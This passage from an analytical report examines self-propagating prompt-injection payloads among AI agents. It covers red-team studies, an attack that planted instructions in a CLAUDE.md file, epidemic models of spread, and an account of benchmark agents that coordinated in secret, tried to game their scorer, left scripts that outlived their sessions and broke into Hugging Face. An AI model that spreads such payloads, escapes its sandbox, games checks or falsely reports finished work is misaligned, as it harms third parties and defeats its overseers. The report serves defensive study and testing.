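A model that resists malicious instructions on a stranger's web page may still follow them when they come from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) reported that models which refused a malicious command given to them directly carried it out when another agent requested it. Ranking instructions by whether they come from the developer, the user or a tool leaves it unclear where another agent's instructions belong. The harness may also make it harder to tell an agent's message from the user's.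 In the mind-virus chain, it labelled each message with the other agent's name but delivered it as part of the user's prompt.

How the owner describes the other agents also affects infection rates. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents they had joined a social network, the rates fell substantially, even with the same payloads. One agent objected that it couldn't verify who its partner was. The researchers' simulated social network, where payloads had to travel in public posts, was even harder to infect.

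In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested two defenses on agents that ran a simulated chemical plant while a malicious instruction spread among them. One was general safety instructions, and the other was "vaccines", which were invented memories of having handled an attack correctly. Both reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at cooperating. The agents had very few tools, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

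The one-paragraph warning could also block legitimate work. Suppose an engineer asks one agent to install a security fix and tell the others to do the same. The warning classes this request as a mind virus because it asks the agent to do something and pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed that the warning blocks payloads, but an owner would also want to know how much legitimate work it blocks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's training left its normal capabilities intact and did not make it refuse more legitimate requests. This suggests that a developer can avoid some of the problem by rewarding models for finishing the task, although a model can pass such checks when working alone and still be too suspicious of other agents' requests.

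### An attack on a working coding agent

Laboratory tests don't show whether models also refuse in practice. In one case, during a week in late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked several open-source projects. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that it exploited their automated workflows, the scripts that run when somebody proposes a change to the code. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude Opus model, but this is the attacker's own claim, so it is weak evidence of how much an AI did alone.

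One target was a project that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The bot replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, a persistent instruction file, with instructions to make unauthorised changes and post fake approvals. According to HEAL Security, Claude Code recognised the attempt and refused. Orca Security also lists the attack as detected and blocked. A second refusal seems to have occurred at the software company Datadog. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's own account, the company credits the injection defences of Anthropic's tool for GitHub workflows.

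So the refusal is reasonably well confirmed, but it covers only one or two attempts by an attacker who had easier options. StepSecurity, whose co-founder disclosed the campaign, lists a full compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in which the bot exploited a badly configured workflow and didn't have to persuade a model. Microsoft (2026) later found a flaw in the same Anthropic tool. Its file-reading function lacked restrictions that applied to its command line, and could reach the key that the workflow used to pay for the model. Anthropic fixed the flaw, but keeping keys out of a model's reach is much safer than relying on its judgement.

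### How to run a test

An owner should start by testing every model the agent might use, including any cheaper model that handles small jobs or takes over when the main one is unavailable. Each should be tested both as a target and as a carrier, because a model that refuses a payload from a partner may still act on one already in its system prompt.

The test has to run in an isolated copy of the real harness, with its usual files, tools and permissions but fake credentials. An owner can't rely on a single figure for the model, because the same model can resist attacks in one setup and fail in another. SuperAlign gives figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against an automated attacker. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8 percent of the time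 with one attempt and 78.6 percent with up to 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

The payloads should vary in how harmful they are and how explicit their copying instructions are. A set of only obvious worms would overestimate the resistance of a model that recognizes them but quotes a whole email when asked politely. The set should also include legitimate requests, such as a notice that should go to every agent, to measure how much useful work the agent refuses.

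For each attempt, the tester should record separately whether the agent performed the action, saved the text, and sent it on. The tester should then start a new session to see whether the saved text reappears, and have a second, clean agent read what the first one sent. The tester should look for evidence in the files and tool calls, because the agent's final reply to its user may look normal.

Repetition matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

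1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At the 3.77 percent that OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on Sol, an attacker would have an even chance after about 18 attempts. An agent that withstands 20 attacks could easily have a failure rate of 10 percent. An owner would need to see about 300 attacks in a row fail to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

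Real attempts are seldom independent, though, as the Opus figures show. If each of the 200 attempts had had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. An average can hide such differences. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are completely safe and each attack on the other half has a 2 percent chance of success. The average is 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 43 percent on a randomly chosen task and 87 percent on a vulnerable one. Testers should therefore report results for each scenario, after one attempt and after many. The scenarios where attacks succeed early are the ones to fix first, because a payload that works there will probably work on other agents with the same model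 and setup.

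## Working out whether the instructions can spread

A test on one agent measures how often it obeys a payload and passes it on. To predict an outbreak, we also need to know how many other agents an infected host reaches before its owner cleans it. Epidemiologists combine the two in the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new hosts each infected host infects. R usually refers to the start of an outbreak, when almost every agent the host reaches is still clean.

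### The threshold

Suppose an infected host has contact with *c* other agents before its owner cleans it, and each contact infects the other agent with probability *p*. Then

R = *c* × *p*

With an R of 2, the first host infects two others, those infect four, and the tenth generation has about a thousand. With an R of 0.5, each generation is half the size of the one before, and an outbreak that starts with one host dies out after reaching 1/(1 − R) hosts on average, which is two including the first. A payload spreads when R is above 1, which means that each host contacts more than 1/*p* others. Papadopoulos and colleagues give this rule of thumb for their own experiments.

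Now suppose that a share *v* of the agents is immune. Contacts with these agents achieve nothing, so each infected host infects only R × (1 − *v*) others. This falls below 1 once

*v* > 1 − 1/R

The population has herd immunity when enough agents are immune that outbreaks die out before reaching most of the susceptible ones. This requires half the agents to be immune if R is 2, and 90 percent if R is 10.

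### An example from measured rates

In the mind-virus study's chains of pairs, carriers with an infected SOUL.md (55 percent success) accounted for 88 percent of encounters, and carriers with the payload in an ordinary file (17 percent) for the other 12. The average chance of infection is

*p* = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

The payload can then spread if each host has more than about two contacts. With five contacts, R is about 2.5, and about 60 percent of the agents would have to be immune to stop it.

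If owners stopped their agents from editing any file that the harness loads automatically, and all carriers then succeeded only 17 percent of the time, five contacts would give an R of 0.85. The outbreak would die out even if no agents were immune. The 17 percent figure is probably too low, though, because the hosts that chose an ordinary file may have been only half-convinced.

The figure of five contacts is made up. The 50 percent figure was measured, but on mostly idle agents, with payloads tuned to their models. The calculation also assumes that each contact is a different, randomly chosen clean agent and that the payload stays equally infectious as it spreads. Infection rates did stay fairly steady along the chains. But in longer runs of 20 hops, some surviving altered copies infected agents more often than the original had, so R could rise during an outbreak.

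If a defence blocks only a share *e* of infections, the share of agents that need it rises to (1 − 1/R)/*e*. In the example, a warning that blocked 90 percent of infections would have to reach 67 percent of agents. A warning that blocked half of them would not stop the spread even if every agent had it, because R would still be 1.25.

### When cleaned hosts catch it again

Deleting a payload from an agent's files leaves the agent as easy to infect as it was before. The standard model for this situation is called SIS, because hosts go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) derives it for illnesses such as flu and notes that it applies equally well to computer viruses. Let *I* be the share of agents that are infected, β the number of others that one infected host would infect per day if all of them were clean, and γ the share of infected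 hosts that owners clean each day. Then

d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*) − γ*I*

The first term is new infections, which slow down as fewer clean agents remain. The second is cleanups. R is β/γ, and if it is above 1, the infected share settles where the two terms balance:

*I* = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R

This is the same formula as the herd immunity threshold, because in both cases the infection stops growing when only 1/R of the agents can still be infected.

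Suppose each host in the example contacts another agent every two days and infects half of those it contacts, so β is 0.25. If owners take ten days on average to clean a host, γ is 0.1 and R is 2.5. The infection then levels off at about 60 percent of the agents, even though owners keep cleaning them. If owners took only four days, R would fall to 1 and the infection could no longer sustain itself.

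Making some agents immune also helps well below the herd immunity threshold. If 40 percent of the agents in this example were immune, the steady infected share would fall from 60 percent of all agents to 20 percent. For a similar reason, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (2026) compares protection schemes by how many individuals they indirectly protect, averaged over all levels of coverage, rather than by the herd immunity threshold.

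If owners make each host immune when they clean it, for instance by adding a warning, the outbreak runs out of hosts to infect. The SIR model describes this case, counting the immune hosts as "recovered". With an R of 2.5 and no further action, about 89 percent of agents would still catch the payload before it died out.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of the SIS model to AI agents. It simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked the other about it. The attacker placed a specially altered image in one agent's album. Only the agent asking the question could infect its partner, so a carrier could spread the image in only half of the rounds on average. The image therefore spreads only if β is greater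 than 2γ, in which case the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

The infection reached nearly all of the million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. Because growth is exponential at first, reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million, if every exposure infects and no agent recovers.

The experiment's design contributed a lot to this speed. All the agents ran the same model, each met a random partner in every round, and the software stored the image exactly. An agent recovered only when newer images pushed the altered one out of its album. The more lasting result is Gu and colleagues' condition for defence, which is to keep β at or below 2γ. They left open how to do this in practice.

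More recent models of this kind still rely on assumed numbers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, a revised version of *ClawWorm*, used an SIS model to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They used their measured success rate, but assumed that each agent had five peers and that 5 percent of infected agents were cleaned per cycle. In the projection, about 95 percent of agents stayed infected. That result follows almost directly from the assumed cleanup rate, because agents catch the payload again almost as soon as their owners clean them. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses an SIR model whose infection and recovery rates, 0.45 and 0.1 per step, are default values.

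*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted the SIS and SIR models to the observed spread of alarm, rather than injected instructions, among agents in a simulated evacuation shelter. SIS fitted better because the alarm persisted, but neither model could match both phases of the spread with one pair of rates. If payloads behave similarly, these models are more useful for judging whether an outbreak can grow than for predicting its course.

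### Resistant and susceptible models together

Agents in a real population run different models. For each model, let *f* be the share of agents that run it, *s* the chance that such an agent takes up a payload when another agent offers it, and *a* the chance that, once infected, it offers the payload in a given contact. If agents meet without regard to which model they run, then

R = *c* × (*f*₁*s*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂*a*₂ + …)

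A model that always refuses payloads adds nothing to the sum, and neither does one that accepts them but never passes them on. If half the agents in the earlier example switched to a model as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.6, R would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, but the payload would still spread.

Averaging the uptake and offer rates separately across models can hide an outbreak. Suppose half the agents run a model that takes up the payload 90 percent of the time and offers it 90 percent of the time, and the other half run a model for which both rates are 10 percent. Each rate averages 50 percent, so with three contacts per host, R appears to be 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The formula multiplies the two rates for each model before averaging, which gives 3 × (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 1.23. The first estimate is too low because the agents most likely to take up the payload are also the most likely to pass it on.

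Agents on the same model may also interact mostly with each other, as when a company runs a large team of them. If the susceptible half of a population has contact only with itself, its R stays at 2.5 however resistant the other half is. Ownership can also be very concentrated. The security firm Wiz found that the roughly 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each (reported in Tran, 2026, *Lessons from Moltbook*). One owner's choice of model or system prompt can therefore protect or expose dozens of agents at once.

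### Networks with hubs

An average of five contacts can also mislead when a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues showed in 2003 how to find the threshold for any network. Write the contacts as a matrix with one row and one column for each agent, a 1 wherever two agents are in contact, and 0 everywhere else. If β is now the infection rate along a single link, the infection can keep going only when

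β/γ > 1/λ

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This number measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each additional step. When every agent has five contacts, λ is 5 and the rule is the same as before. *A Quantum-Compliant Formulation for Network Epidemic Control* (2025) ties R to the largest eigenvalue in a similar way.

A star-shaped network shows why the average is not enough. One hub has contact with 100 agents that have no other contacts. The average is only about two contacts per agent, but λ is 10. Suppose an infected agent sends the payload along each of its links 0.2 times on average before its owner cleans it. Using the average number of contacts, R is 0.4. But an infected hub infects about 20 agents, which together send the payload back to the hub about four times after its owner has cleaned it. That is fourfold growth in two steps, or an average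 factor of 2 per step. Making the hub immune stops the spread immediately.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in 2001 that in networks with very large hubs, the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A payload spreads along links, so it disproportionately reaches agents with many contacts. If *k* is an agent's number of contacts and angle brackets mean an average over all agents, the agents reached this way have ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ contacts on average. When the hubs are large enough, this average grows without limit as the network grows. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are low but not zero.

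Suppose that 990 agents have four contacts each and ten hubs have 200 each, and that each contact has a 5 percent chance of infection. Following the links leads to agents with about 70 contacts on average, so R is about 3.5. Using the population average of about six contacts would give an R of only 0.3. Stopping the spread by protecting agents at random would require making about 71 percent of them immune. Protecting just the ten hubs, 1 percent of the population, would leave only agents with at most four contacts, and R could be no higher than 0.2.

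Defenders first have to find the hubs, which may be popular skills or widely read documents. The mind-virus study gives a small example of how the layout of contacts affects spread. In one version of its coding team, the infected agent could message only one teammate, which could reach the others. The payload seldom got past that teammate, but the researchers had evolved it for a team where everyone could be reached directly.

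### Posts on a social network

The arithmetic so far suggests that a social network should be an excellent place for a payload, since one post can have many readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on a local copy of Moltbook, which they named Clawstagram and filled with posts written by six agents. A clean agent then browsed the site, whose newest post contained the payload. If the agent saved the payload in its files, the researchers wiped its context, added two hours' worth of new posts, and let it post again. That post became the payload for the next agent.

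Long searches using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash turned up posts that infected the first agent. None spread to a second agent, even when the agents had an empty SOUL.md and the payload was only an instruction to create a harmless text file. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts distracted them. Infected agents also diluted the payload when they wrote their own posts. For example, one payload listed the steps of a "welcome ritual", and the infected agent turned it into a meditation on the process of arriving. If *p* is effectively zero at the second hop, more readers won't help the payload spread.

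The only payload that partly worked had an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md. The resulting posts infected about 60 percent of Gemini 3 Flash agents and about 5 percent of GPT-5.4 agents in one hop, but did not work on Haiku. The team did not test whether the spread continued. Even a 5 percent infection rate is enough to keep it going if more than 20 agents read each post.

Clawstagram differed from a real site in ways that might have hindered the payload. For example, agents sometimes recognised the few other accounts and may have seen little point in posting to them again. On the other hand, the researchers made sure that each agent saw the infected post.

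Data from the real Moltbook suggest the same. After removing a large spam campaign, Papadopoulos and colleagues examined about 700,000 posts and identified roughly 2,000 as attempts to start something like a mind virus. The most prominent was a request for agents to post in a particular forum and append the invitation to everything they wrote afterwards. Some agents complied, but seven synchronised bots wrote most of the posts, and when those bots stopped, the others soon stopped too. This suggests an R well below 1. The only possible exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, where activity lasted a little longer after the main account slowed down. However, people had also heard of it elsewhere online, so human owners may have caused some of that activity.

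A large number of injections on a site doesn't show that they are spreading. Tran cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections in Moltbook's first 72 hours, most of them from one actor. Estimating R requires knowing which posts came from agents that an earlier post had infected.

### Documents passed between assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) found much more spread in a different setting. The researchers simulated people with personal assistants running on OpenClaw. The assistants had private memories and could not message each other, but their users asked them to read and write documents that other people's assistants later read. In the main experiments, the payload made an infected assistant send its new documents through the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the full payload.

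Both obstacles from Clawstagram were much weaker here because the server undid the dilution and the text arrived in a file that the user had asked the assistant to read. Without the server, assistants that already held the payload left it out of 32 percent of the documents they wrote at the first hop, and about 65 percent at the next two.

The researchers also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants, three infected documents at the start, and three runs for each model. They reconstructed who had infected whom and calculated R directly. The last column of the table shows the herd immunity formula applied to the early R.

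| Model | R, early infections | R, later infections | Agents infected by the end | Immune share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% | 37% |

R fell later because few clean agents remained. The early figures are rough because each rests on 19 to 30 infections, and a single agent that infected 19 others raised Kimi's figure. They also depend on how long the simulation ran, because nobody cleaned the infected agents. Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a mix of models.

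In the smaller simulations, assistants that read an infected document adopted the payload's goal 69 to 100 percent of the time, with Luna the lowest and DeepSeek the highest. But only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, so the spread was limited mainly by how often assistants came across the payload. In the larger simulations, the number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. More dangerous instructions spread somewhat less well. With goals such as weakening a security control, the share of Luna runs in which the payload reached a fourth hop fell from 24 to 8 percent.

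These figures apply to payloads that the researchers had tuned for each model. Tuning for Luna took 4,002 trial runs, but the model calls cost only about $199. On Grok 4.6, they stopped the search because of its cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. So an R below 1 for today's known payloads is only limited reassurance against an attacker who can afford to keep searching.

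The spread was very uneven. In the larger simulations, 53 percent of infected agents infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69 percent of infections. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the agent whose documents the most others read. About 92 percent of active agents eventually caught the payload whether they had many contacts or few, but those with many contacts infected more others afterwards. The team suggests screening the documents of the most widely read agents first, which fits the theory of hubs, though they did not simulate it. Uneven spread also means that many introductions die out by chance even when R is above 1, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a population is safe.

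The SIS model assumes that a host stops infecting others once its owner has cleaned it, but this assumption fails when agents share documents. One document in a DeepSeek run infected 14 agents over 41 time steps, long after its author had last touched it. In another run, an agent resisted the payload in its starting document, but three others were infected when they later read the same document, and those infections led to most of the outbreak. One chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then resumed. A host's contacts therefore have to include every agent that later reads what it left behind, and a quiet period doesn't prove that an outbreak is over.

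### Estimating R from an operator's logs

Nobody appears to have published the figures needed to calculate R for agents in real use. The most important missing figure is the number of contacts, meaning how many agents controlled by other people a typical agent reads from in a week, and how unevenly those contacts are distributed. We also don't know which models are in contact with which, what share of agents have an effective warning, how long owners take to notice and clean an infected agent, or how often a cleaned agent catches the payload again. The simulations give values for *p*, but their conditions may be far from ordinary use.

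An operator with many agents can measure some of this without an infection. The logs should record every time one agent reads something another wrote, including files and posts as well as messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* built its contact networks from this kind of record. The logs should also keep the timestamp of each read, because a payload can only travel from an earlier document to a later one. The operator should count text from outside agents separately, since it can't see what happens to those agents.

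Estimating the chance of infection requires testing each model as a target and as a carrier. For every pair of agents, the operator can then estimate how many times the first would infect the second before somebody cleaned the first and removed its infected files. Standard numerical software can calculate R, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these estimates. The matrix accounts for both mixed models and hubs. To see what protecting a particular agent would achieve, the operator can set its row and column to zero and recalculate R.

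If an outbreak happens, investigators can calculate R directly from the logs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* dates each infection to when the agent first saved the payload's goal or wrote an infected document, and attributes it to the last document the agent had read from an infected source. R is the average number of infections attributed to each host. This average should exclude newly infected hosts, because they have not had time to infect others and would make R look too low. Counting only agents that misbehave would miss hosts that carry the payload without misbehaving.

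Small outbreaks give very uncertain estimates of R. If ten hosts have infected eight others, the estimate is 0.8, but chance alone could produce that result if the true R were anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.6, and uneven spread widens the range further. Even if R is below 1, an operator isn't safe if payloads keep arriving from outside. At an R of 0.8, each arrival that infects one agent leads to an average of five infected agents, counting the first, so ten such arrivals a month would leave the operator with about 50 agents to clean.

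## Estimating what hijacked agents could achieve

R roughly indicates how many hosts a parasitic AI could gain, but not what it could do with them. A thousand agents that can only draft emails are mostly a nuisance, whereas one agent with access to a company's payments could do serious damage. Estimating the threat requires first identifying what limits a single host, and then working out which of those limits matter less when there are many hosts.

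### Seven limits on a host

Adding hosts helps least when the limit is the ability of the hosts' model. If a step is too hard for that model, a hundred agents running it will mostly fail. A stronger model, in a better host or a remote controller, can plan for them, but each host still has to carry out its own part. Its model also has to comply with the plan, and the infected agents in the mind-virus study seldom attempted a serious attack.

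Permissions limit each host to the tools and accounts its owner has given it. Hijacking more hosts gives the rogue AI more tools and accounts to choose from, though it doesn't widen any one agent's permissions. A host that finds a password can also pass it to the others.

A host's context window limits how much of a plan, or of a victim's files, it can consider at once. Several hosts can divide up documents and exchange summaries, but this works poorly when a step depends on considering many details together, such as finding a flaw that involves distant parts of a large program. Coordination also takes up space in the window, because each host has to read what the others have written.

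A session ends when the host finishes its task, and the next may not begin until the owner or a timer starts it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks with few restrictions. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so the agents could have worked through long projects alone, but they very rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. A payload would have to make a hijacked agent keep working on its own. If there are several hosts, one can continue from another's notes, so a project can outlast any single session.

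Owners and model providers often cap what an agent may spend. Each hijacked agent has its own cap, so a rogue AI can spend more in total by hijacking more agents, but spending up to the cap runs up a bill that draws attention.

A host agent's assigned work competes with the rogue AI's tasks. In the mind-virus study, a coding task often made infected agents forget the payload. In a large population, some hosts will be idle at any moment, but the rogue AI can't rely on a particular host being available at a particular time.

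The chance of being noticed is the one limit that gets worse with more hosts. If each owner has a 1 percent chance per day of noticing an infection, a thousand hosts lead to about ten discoveries a day. Losing ten hosts hardly matters, but if one of their owners publishes the payload or reports the command channel, all the other owners know what to look for.

### How much work one agent can finish

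The best-known measurements of a single agent's ability come from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and reports the results as a time horizon. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model may take more or less time.

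In February 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, and a correction the next month lowered this to about 12. Its 80 percent horizon was about one hour. A rogue AI using such a host could therefore expect it to complete about 80 percent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and about half of those that take a working day and a half. By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, because the test tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

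If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one, or roughly four hours for Opus 4.6. The measured value is much shorter, which suggests that the model fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones, so success depends heavily on the kind of task. Other agents running the same model would probably fail at the same tasks, which makes them less useful as substitutes.

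These figures go out of date quickly, because METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57 percent.

METR's time horizons probably overstate what a hijacked agent could do. The models METR tested had generous budgets, the tools they needed and no other work to do. Nobody was trying to stop them, and they had no reason to refuse. METR also used tasks that a computer could score, so the results provide little evidence about fraud or influence, where success depends on how people react.

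### Twenty steps in a row

Many projects consist of steps that all have to work. If a host completes each step with probability *p*, its chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps and a 90 percent chance of completing each, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

Now suppose that three hosts try each step, that their failures are independent, and that the parasite can always recognise a correct result. A step then fails only if all three hosts fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. The chance of completing the whole project is

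(1 − 0.1³)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Using three unreliable hosts per step turns a project that would usually fail into one that almost always succeeds, but this result depends entirely on the two assumptions.

Hosts that run the same model or have read the same wrong information can fail together. Suppose half of the failures are shared, so that all hosts fail together on 5 percent of steps. The project's chance of success then falls to about 36 percent, and adding a thousand more hosts to each step would not raise it.

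Checking can also fail. Suppose the hosts work through the steps in order, repeating each one until a checker accepts the result, and the checker accepts every correct result but also half of the wrong ones. The project then succeeds about 34 percent of the time, because a single accepted wrong result ruins every later step.

| Assumptions | Chance per step | Chance of all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
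| One host | 90% | 12% |
| Three hosts, independent failures, reliable checking | 99.9% | 98% |
| Three hosts, half of failures shared | 95.0% | 36% |
| Three hosts, checker accepts half of wrong results | 94.7% | 34% |
| Both weaknesses together | 92.4% | 21% |
| Three hosts, all failures shared or no checking at all | 90% | 12% |

There is good evidence that agents are unreliable at checking their own work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with little human oversight. Some of Claude's supposed discoveries were public information, and the attackers had to validate everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report that they had finished a task when they hadn't.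 One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking whether the secret was gone.

Some steps are easier to check than others. The parasite can check a stolen password by trying it, but it is much harder to tell whether a summary of a company's plans is accurate or whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk of detection. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of alerting somebody, 20 attempts have about a 10 percent chance of doing so, and 60 attempts about 26 percent. With reliable checking, the parasite could stop at the first success and would need only about 22 attempts on average. If it instead compensates for poor checking by having every host try every step, it is easier to catch as well as less likely to succeed.

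The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each failure as final. At 80 percent reliability per hour, a 12-hour task would succeed about 7 percent of the time, yet Opus 4.6 completed tasks of that length about half the time, probably partly because agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. The formula is therefore most useful for steps a host can't repeat, such as messaging someone who may become suspicious.

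### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of what many coordinated agents can do comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike hijacked hosts, these agents were all run by one company, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". The incident therefore gives an idea of what a large group can do when most of the limits a hijacked host would face are loosened.

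OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks seem impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198.

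OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

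The agents started with Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet. On 11 July they began running commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

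Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed the police. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. For example, the agents tried to find out how OpenAI scored their answers, but each agent shut down as soon as it submitted one. Some therefore left scripts to post information about the scoring to the message board after they shut down. Leaving a script could ruin an agent's own result, so other agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left.

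Handing over work helped agents get around limits on session length and spending. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. When a technical reset wiped an agent's recent memory, its messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

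Coordination created its own problems. One agent created a personal mailbox because the main message list had become too long. Another announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

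The group also made a mistake that shows how much shared failures matter. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted a correct one for any task. They held back because the benchmark's paper had led them to expect the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Hundreds more agents joined without correcting the mistaken belief, because they picked it up from the board.

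The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. But many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The attack might have achieved more if they had continued.

OpenAI had missed opportunities to stop the agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts, but OpenAI did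 not link the intrusion to its agents until 20 July.

A parasitic AI would have difficulty assembling a group like this. About 95 percent of the agents ran one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents had similar tasks, and no owners were waiting for them to finish other work. Some also had much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can get, and OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding the system prompt and harness from its commercial coding agent cut attempts to break into outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but it is plausible that the commercial setup reduces such attempts.

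Hijacked agents might do better than OpenAI's agents in two respects. They would already have legitimate access inside many organisations, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break into one. They would also belong to hundreds of owners, each of whom would see only one agent behaving oddly, so nobody would have the overview that OpenAI could have had.

The account of the incident is fairly reliable about its scale but less reliable about the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study over a thousand transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators warn that the agents they used for reading may have exaggerated how impressive and well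 coordinated the attackers were.

### Whether a parasite can exceed its hosts

One view is that a parasitic AI can never be more capable than its hosts. If none of the hosts' models can design a new pathogen or break into a well-protected system, the parasite can't either, however many hosts it has. This would let defenders estimate the danger in advance, since anyone can test the models that people commonly use for agents.

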